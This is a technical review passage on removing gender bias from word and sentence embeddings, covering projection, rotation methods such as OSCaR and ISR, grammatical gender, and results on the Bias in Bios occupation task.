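Exempting gender-specific words, as hard debiasing does, makes the most sense for a general-purpose embedding table, where *father* and *mother* should stay distinct. It is less clear whether names should be exempt. *Robert* strongly suggests that a person is male, although the name isn't male by definition.

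Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, applied hard debiasing to Japanese nouns and exempted a translated list of gendered words. Some English pairs dropped out because their Japanese translations have no gender. For example, *postwoman* becomes "postal worker". To check whether meaning survived, they found the original vector closest to each edited one and used a classifier to assign that vector's word to one of five news categories. Accuracy fell from 94.9% before the edit to 85.5% after, so the other words lost some of their meaning even though gendered words were exempt.

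This is a surprisingly large loss from removing one direction. A word whose vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the gender direction still has a cosine of 0.98 with its original vector after the projection, so the search should nearly always return the same word. The program might have scaled the two sets of vectors differently, which could explain part of the loss.

Sugino and Itoh then subtracted only a fraction of each word's gender component, from 0.7 for politics and business to 0.9 for sports and entertainment. Accuracy recovered to 93.3%. But a linear classifier can still detect gender after partial subtraction. If 30% of the component remains, for example, the classifier can give that direction more weight.

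Projecting every word treats names like all other words, and it is still the better choice for hiding gender from a program trained on the whole table.

### Rotating gender away from occupation

Dev's thesis, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020), calls linear projection "too aggressive" because it also erases valuable information. In *OSCaR* (2020), short for orthogonal subspace correction and rectification, Dev, Phillips and two colleagues proposed an alternative that keeps the gender direction and makes it perpendicular to a second direction, such as occupation.

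In an example from *VERB* (2021), which presents a visualisation tool for such edits, the gender direction comes from words like *he*, *she*, *man* and *woman*, and the occupation direction from words like *engineer*, *lawyer*, *nurse* and *maid*. OSCaR changes a word's two coordinates in the plane spanned by these directions and leaves the other 298 unchanged.

Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) in the plane and the occupation direction is (0.6, 0.8), 53 degrees away. OSCaR turns a word at (0.6, 0.8) by 37 degrees to (0, 1), where it has no gender component, and leaves a word at (1, 0) in place. Words in between turn by a smaller angle, which keeps the change smooth. Projecting out gender would instead move the two words to (0, 0.8) and (0, 0), which would erase the second word's whole component in the plane. But OSCaR's angle of rotation varies from word to word, so unlike a projection,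 it isn't linear and doesn't preserve exact analogies.

In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*, Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that OSCaR often fails to make two concept directions perpendicular. If the relevant word vectors lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, rotating them about the origin doesn't correct the angle between the concepts. In a test with gendered words and pleasant or unpleasant words, the dot product between the two directions, which is zero when they are perpendicular, rose from 0.029 to 0.128 after one application and 0.667 after ten.

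Their method, iterative subspace rectification (ISR), moves the origin to the average of the four word groups' means, rotates the vectors, then moves the origin back and repeats. The dot product fell to zero within three rounds. In the notation of the earlier section on association tests, this sets T·N to zero for the words used in the fit, so the method guarantees a near-zero WEAT score on those words.

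Aboagye and colleagues also tested each method on unseen words by fitting it on half of a longer word list and measuring the association on the other half. To see whether gendered words kept their meaning, they randomly split the lists of male and female terms in half and used WEAT to check whether each half was still closer to the rest of its own list than to terms of the other gender. The score is at most 2 and would be about zero if the difference between male and female terms had disappeared.

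| Edit | Separation of male and female terms | Gender and career/family, unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.767 | 0.908 |
| Projection of one direction | 1.269 | 0.611 |
| Hard debiasing | 1.196 | 0.663 |
| INLP | 0.553 | 0.184 |
| OSCaR | 1.587 | 0.540 |
| ISR | 1.768 | 0.373 |

(For OSCaR and ISR, the scores in the middle column come from rotations that separated gender from pleasantness, not from career and family.)

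ISR kept the whole difference between male and female terms. It removed 59% of the association with career and family when tested on unseen words, and 99% when tested on the words it was fitted on. INLP removed more of the association but also removed most of the difference between *he* words and *she* words. Hard debiasing scored low on separation despite its exemptions, probably because equalising moves many of the listed words.

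A high separation score also means that gender is easy to predict from gendered words, so ISR can't linearly guard the whole table. Haghighatkhah and colleagues make a related objection to OSCaR, which removes only the link between gender and one chosen attribute. *VERB* also acknowledges that some associations can remain.

Rotation works best when users know which stereotype matters and still need gender information for another task. After ISR, they can change the coordinate system so that gender occupies a single coordinate, then drop that coordinate when sorting résumés and keep it when resolving pronouns. Aboagye and colleagues extend the method to three concepts, but each additional concept needs its own word lists.

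### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, *luna* (moon) is feminine and *sol* (sun) is masculine, and articles and adjectives agree with them, so the two nouns occur in different contexts for purely grammatical reasons. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) found that vectors for inanimate nouns of the same gender are closer together than vectors for nouns of different genders. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that this effect is larger than the effect of stereotypes such as the link between men and careers.

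Grammatical gender is a problem for INLP's automatic labels. In Spanish, the words furthest along the *él* (he) minus *ella* (she) direction would probably include many names of objects, labelled by their grammatical gender. A classifier trained on them would learn grammatical gender, and projecting out its direction could remove information about agreement that translation software needs. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, whose experiments are all in English, warn of this. Words for men are almost always grammatically masculine too, so the labels alone can't separate grammatical gender from gender that is part of a word's meaning.

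Removing grammatical gender can also improve embeddings. In Spanish, *luna* (moon) shares a gender with *mesa* (table) but not with *sol* (sun), though the moon is no more like a table than like the sun. Gonen and colleagues neutralised gender marking in the training text, which improved the quality of the vectors both within a language and across languages. In this case, the edit is meant to change a word's neighbours. Debiasing methods applied to finished vectors failed to remove the effect of grammatical gender, and neutralising the text worked well only with careful use of a morphological analyser for the language.

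*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) separates the two signals with two directions. A linear classifier trained on nouns finds a grammatical direction g, and it predicts grammatical gender with an accuracy of 0.92 in Spanish and 0.83 in French. Word pairs for men and women give a second direction d, from which the method removes the grammatical part:

d' = d − (d·g)g.

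The gender information left after removing grammatical gender is meant to reflect social gender. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan argued in 2022 that measuring bias in gendered languages requires separating the two.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, remove the grammatical direction instead and check the effect on social gender. They use about 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French. Noun reduction is the share of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns that disappears. Occupation preservation is the share of the gap that remains for 100 pairs such as *profesor* and *profesora*.

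| Direction removed | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | 0.930 | 0.821 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 |

In one passage, Xiao and Li describe measuring both gaps along the direction they removed. That would always give zero, so the scores must come from the separate semantic gender direction they mention elsewhere.

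They conclude from the first row that grammatical gender is a shift between two groups of words rather than something a linear boundary separates. A simpler explanation is that this edit, mean projection, makes the two groups' averages equal, which closes the gap between them along every direction. The score falls short of 1 partly because they tested on nouns they hadn't used to compute the averages. Aboagye and colleagues also found that differences between averages define concepts in fixed English word vectors more reliably than classifier directions do.

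Xiao and Li used vectors from BERT-style models rather than fixed word vectors. Their cleanest estimate of the direction came from template sentences that varied little apart from the noun. A fixed word vector combines all the contexts in which the word appears in the training text, so separating grammar from social meaning is probably harder with fixed vectors.

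## Performance on tasks that use the projected vectors

People who use projected word vectors in another program need to know whether the program still works well and whether it treats men and women alike. Nearly all the evidence comes from one task, predicting people's occupations from short biographies.

### The biography test

De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced this task in 2019 with Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 biographies from the web. Each has two labels, one of 28 occupations and a gender (male or female). The occupations are very unbalanced. In the version used by Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, 91% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons are women. (Their table has it the other way round, probably because someone swapped the column headings.)

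A classifier trained on such data may learn to guess "nurse" more readily when a biography is about a woman. The usual measure of this is the true-positive-rate gap. The true positive rate for an occupation is the share of its members whom the classifier recognises, and the gap is the difference between women and men:

gap for y = P(predicts y | woman, true occupation y) − P(predicts y | man, true occupation y).

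If a classifier correctly labels 60% of female surgeons and 75% of male surgeons, the gap for surgeons is −0.15. To get a single score, Ravfogel and colleagues square the 28 gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. Prost and colleagues average the absolute values instead. For gaps of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, the first method gives 0.18 and the second 0.12, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

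Researchers also correlate the gaps with the share of women in each occupation. A high correlation means the classifier recognises women best in occupations where they are already common, so using it in hiring could reinforce the imbalance.

A small gap between men and women means little unless accuracy is also good. A program that answers "professor" for everyone has a gap of zero in every occupation, but it is right only about 30% of the time, even though professors are the largest group.

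### Refitting the task's last layer

INLP refits a gender classifier after each projection, and the task experiments also refit the classifier that predicts occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues treat a neural network as an encoder, which turns a text into a vector, followed by a linear layer, which turns the vector into a decision. They train the whole network for the task, freeze the encoder, learn a projection for its output vectors, and retrain the linear layer on the projected vectors. If the input is a sum of pretrained word vectors, only the linear layer needs training.

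Refitting helps because the old weights may depend on what the projection deleted. For example, a task classifier might learn the score x₁ − 0.8x₂, where x₂ only cancels noise in x₁. If the projection deletes x₁, the old weights give −0.8x₂, which is only noise. Refitting can set the weight on x₂ to zero or to a more useful value.

The refitted layer's scores can still differ between men and women in the same occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the layer can't use gender because it was trained only on linearly guarded vectors.

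### Results with word vectors

In the experiment closest to ordinary word embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues represent each biography by the sum of its words' FastText vectors. Because projection is linear, projecting the sum gives the same result as projecting each word vector and then summing. The removed directions come from biographies labelled with a person's gender, whereas the earlier GloVe experiments used words labelled by their position between *he* and *she*.

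| Edit to FastText vectors | Occupation accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 0.184 |
| 150 rounds of INLP | 73.0 | 0.089 |
| 150 rounds of INLP, reproduced | 73.6 | 0.103 |
| Mean projection for each occupation | 75.6 | 0.092 |

INLP halved the gap and lowered accuracy by five points. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women fell from 0.896 to 0.425. De-Arteaga and colleagues had lowered it only to 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns from the text, so the projection also removed less obvious cues. If the vectors have FastText's usual 300 dimensions, the 150 rounds remove half of the dimensions.

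The last two rows come from Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who computed a separate mean difference between women and men for each of the 28 occupations. Their method kept two more points of accuracy than INLP and left a similar gap.

Both teams also tried plain word counts, with one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary. In the original experiment, INLP raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, but the reproduction reached only 77.1%, so the improvement may not be reliable. Word counts make it easy to see what the projection changes, because projecting the input has the same effect as projecting the classifier's weights. The weights for *ms.*, *mr.*, *his* and *her* changed most, though some other words with large changes had no clear connection to gender.

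Haghighatkhah and colleagues report a gap of 0.001 for mean projection on word counts, which can't be right if they computed it the same way as the other gaps. The dataset has only 136 female rappers, so about 34 of them would be in the test set. If the classifier recognises 70% of them, chance alone produces a typical gap of about 0.08 for that occupation, enough to raise the combined score to about 0.015. They may have averaged positive and negative gaps that cancelled out.

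### Hard debiasing can widen the gap

Prost and colleagues tested edited word embeddings in a more realistic setting. They fed 100-dimensional GloVe vectors into a recurrent neural network, which reads a biography word by word, and kept the vectors fixed while the network learned to predict the person's occupation. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the person's gender from the network's last internal vector.

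| Word vectors | Occupation accuracy (%) | Gap | Gender accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8 | 0.091 | 86 |
| Original, explicit gender words deleted from the text | 80.4 | 0.070 | 68 |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7 | 0.119 | 88 |
| All words projected, pairs equalised | 81.7 | 0.069 | 66 |
| All words projected, no equalising | 81.5 | 0.103 | not reported |
| Pairs equalised, no projection | 81.7 | 0.080 | not reported |

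Hard debiasing made the classifier less fair. Prost and colleagues explain this with the average gender component of each biography's words. About 95% of the words are neutral, and their components vary so much that they mask the contribution of words like *he* and *she*. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' components to zero and leaves those of the gendered words unchanged, so the person's gender becomes easier to infer from the average.

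Projecting every word and also equalising the pairs worked best. This gives *he* and *she* the same vector, which hides the person's gender about as well as deleting the words but keeps the information that a pronoun is present. That is probably why accuracy barely fell.

Projection without equalising increased the gap from 0.091 to 0.103. Prost and colleagues suspect that projection alone leaves too much information in explicitly gendered words. *He* and *she* differ slightly in other directions, and a neural network can learn to rely on a small but consistent difference. The result counts against the simple edit that Dev and Phillips proposed, but the increase is small, and Prost and colleagues don't say how much the gap varies between training runs.

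All these edits use a direction from word pairs. There seems to be no comparable test of a nonlinear network trained on a word table edited with INLP, mean projection or LEACE. The FastText results come from a linear classifier and may be too optimistic for such a network, which could use the nonlinear gender information that these methods leave behind.

### Results with sentence vectors

BERT computes a single vector for a whole biography, and this vector depends on word order and context, so results with BERT are only indirect evidence about word embeddings. They do, however, allow a closer comparison of the methods. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions with principal component analysis, applied each edit, and then refitted the occupation classifier. "Frozen" vectors come from BERT as published, and "fine-tuned" vectors come from a copy trained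 further to predict occupations.

| Vectors and edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no edit | 99.32 | 79.14 | 0.145 |
| Frozen, R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.48 | 78.86 | 0.109 |
| Frozen, R-LACE, 100 dimensions | 52.77 | 77.28 | 0.102 |
| Frozen, INLP, 1 round | 98.98 | 79.09 | 0.137 |
| Frozen, INLP, 100 rounds | 53.21 | 71.94 | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned, no edit | 96.89 | 85.12 | 0.123 |
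| Fine-tuned, R-LACE, 1 dimension | 54.59 | 85.09 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned, INLP, 100 rounds | 53.04 | 84.98 | 0.113 |

(Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.52% of the time.)

When the vectors are frozen, removing one well-chosen direction achieves most of the reduction in the gap. R-LACE lowers the gap to 0.109 and reduces accuracy by 0.3 points. Running INLP for 100 rounds lowers the gap only slightly further and reduces accuracy by 7.2 points.

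INLP probably does more damage than R-LACE because each round removes whatever still predicts gender, which in this dataset includes information about occupation. This may also be why INLP lost five points on FastText vectors. The number of deleted dimensions doesn't explain INLP's loss, because R-LACE can delete 100 dimensions and lose less than two points.

With fine-tuned vectors, however, the gap falls by only 0.006, about half its standard deviation across training runs (0.011), even though R-LACE makes gender almost impossible for a linear classifier to predict. The earlier layers may already have used gender to predict the occupation, in which case removing the gender direction at the last layer would come too late to affect the prediction.

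Saillenfest and Lemberger trained nonlinear occupation classifiers on frozen BERT vectors after applying LEOPARD. With 250 dimensions left, the gap fell from 0.156 to 0.106 and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 70.1%. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.13. With 50 dimensions left, the gap was 0.082, but accuracy was only 54.1%. Protecting against nonlinear classifiers therefore reduces accuracy much more than linear guarding does, at least with this method.

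How much accuracy is lost also depends on how closely the task is tied to the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this in their INLP paper by training a classifier to predict whether tweets in African American English and Standard American English were happy or sad. When the tweets for each sentiment were split evenly between the dialects, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%, and the gap between the dialects from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy had come from guessing the sentiment from the dialect, which INLP is meant to prevent. But 67% is also well below the 76% that the classifier reached without this shortcut, so INLP seems to have removed real information about sentiment too.

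### When the choice of method stops mattering

Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE delete the same direction when there are two genders. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted after any of the three therefore makes the same predictions, if its weights are not penalized and the training loss has a single best solution.

The two-coordinate example from the section on choosing a direction shows why. Mean projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), LEACE turns it into (0.8x₂, x₂), and SPLINCE, for the target used there, turns it into (x₂, x₂). A classifier with weights a and b then computes one of these scores:

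- bx₂ after mean projection
- (0.8a + b)x₂ after LEACE
- (a + b)x₂ after SPLINCE

In all three cases, the classifier can produce whichever multiple of x₂ is best for the task. In general, an invertible linear map connects any two of the edited sets of vectors, and refitting the classifier adjusts its weights to undo that map.

A penalty on large weights makes the three methods differ. The smallest a² + b² that produces the score 2x₂ is 4 after mean projection, 2.44 after LEACE and 2 after SPLINCE. The penalty for using x₂ is therefore smallest after SPLINCE.

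On BERT vectors with all 28 occupations, the choice of projection mattered only without refitting. Without refitting, accuracy was 78.4% after mean projection and 81.1% after both LEACE and SPLINCE, compared with 81.3% before the edit. After refitting, all three scored between 81.4% and 81.7%, even though Holstege and colleagues used a penalty. The gaps after refitting were also similar, at 0.129 to 0.133, compared with 0.142 for unedited vectors.

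SPLINCE's advantage is clearer when gender and occupation are strongly linked. Holstege and colleagues built training sets for recognising professors in which up to 90% of one gender were professors and 90% of the other were not. At that level, LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance between the vectors and the occupation label, and mean projection kept 0.1%. SPLINCE keeps all of it by design and gave higher accuracy on a test set where gender and occupation were unrelated. The advantage vanished as they reduced the penalty towards zero, as the theorem predicts.

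### Why linear guarding doesn't ensure equal treatment

Under linear guarding, every linear score has the same average for women as for men, which can conflict with treating people in the same occupation alike. Suppose that a linear classifier gives each biography a "nurse" score and that nurses of either gender score d higher on average than other people of that gender. If a share p of the women and a share q of the men are nurses, and the other women and men have average scores of f and m, then guarding requires

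f + pd = m + qd, so f − m = −(p − q)d.

When more women than men are nurses, female nurses must on average score lower than male nurses. In Prost and colleagues' data, p is about 9.4% and q is about 0.8%, so the difference in average scores is fairly small, at 8.6% of d. In the most extreme professor experiment, the difference would be 80% of d.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for a task with two classes. If the task label and the attribute are associated, no linear score of guarded vectors can both distinguish the classes and have equal averages for the two groups within each class. So some information about the attribute must remain among people with the same task label, which the paper calls conditional leakage.

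One test of LEACE used chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means guessing. After LEACE, a linear classifier for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit. On new images, attackers who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes, with a score of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the edit. These attackers could use neural networks; with logistic regression alone, the score after LEACE was 0.606.

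LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score for predicting the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. An alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis and lets the overall averages differ. It leaked about as much as LEACE (0.767) but kept the diagnosis score at 0.865.

He and colleagues didn't test TC-LEACE on biographies, where its benefit may be small. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, it had a clear advantage only when the two attributes were strongly associated. The difference of 8.6 percentage points for nurses falls in the range where it had almost no advantage.

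Haghighatkhah and colleagues' mean projections for the biographies similarly targeted the difference between women and men within each occupation. This approach is better suited to reducing the true-positive-rate gap than overall guarding is, but it doesn't necessarily hide gender across the whole dataset. Because more women than men are nurses, the average vectors for women and men can still differ overall.

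Even equal averages within every occupation wouldn't guarantee equal true positive rates. The classifier chooses the occupation with the highest score, so its decisions also depend on how widely the scores spread. With three or more occupations, it can separate the genders completely. Suppose that after guarding, all the women have the value 0 on some coordinate u, while half the men have −1 and half have 1. Both averages are 0. A classifier with the scores −u, 0.5 and u for three occupations assigns every woman to the second and every man to the first or third. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) showed that a classifier with several classes can indirectly recover an attribute that a linear classifier can't predict.

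A neural network doesn't need several output classes to do this, because it can compute u² internally.

### Embedding measures and bias in applications

A better score on an embedding test doesn't reliably mean a fairer application. Hard debiasing removes the gender component of every neutral word, yet it raised the gap in Prost and colleagues' network from 0.091 to 0.119. R-LACE reduced gender prediction from fine-tuned BERT vectors almost to chance but left the gap nearly unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between the two is "not clear cut". In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had compared embedding measures such as WEAT with bias in trained applications and found no reliable correlation.

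One reason a gap remains is that the application learns from its own training data. Editing the word vectors doesn't change the fact that most nurses in the biographies are women, and a network can learn this association from any words that women and men use differently. Prost and colleagues could still predict gender with 68% accuracy after deleting the explicit gender words from the text. Deleting these words and editing the word vectors both left a gap of about 0.07, so much of what remained probably came from the biographies. Some of the gap is also due to chance. The score averages absolute values, so even a perfectly fair classifier would score above zero when some occupations have only a few dozen women or men in the test set.
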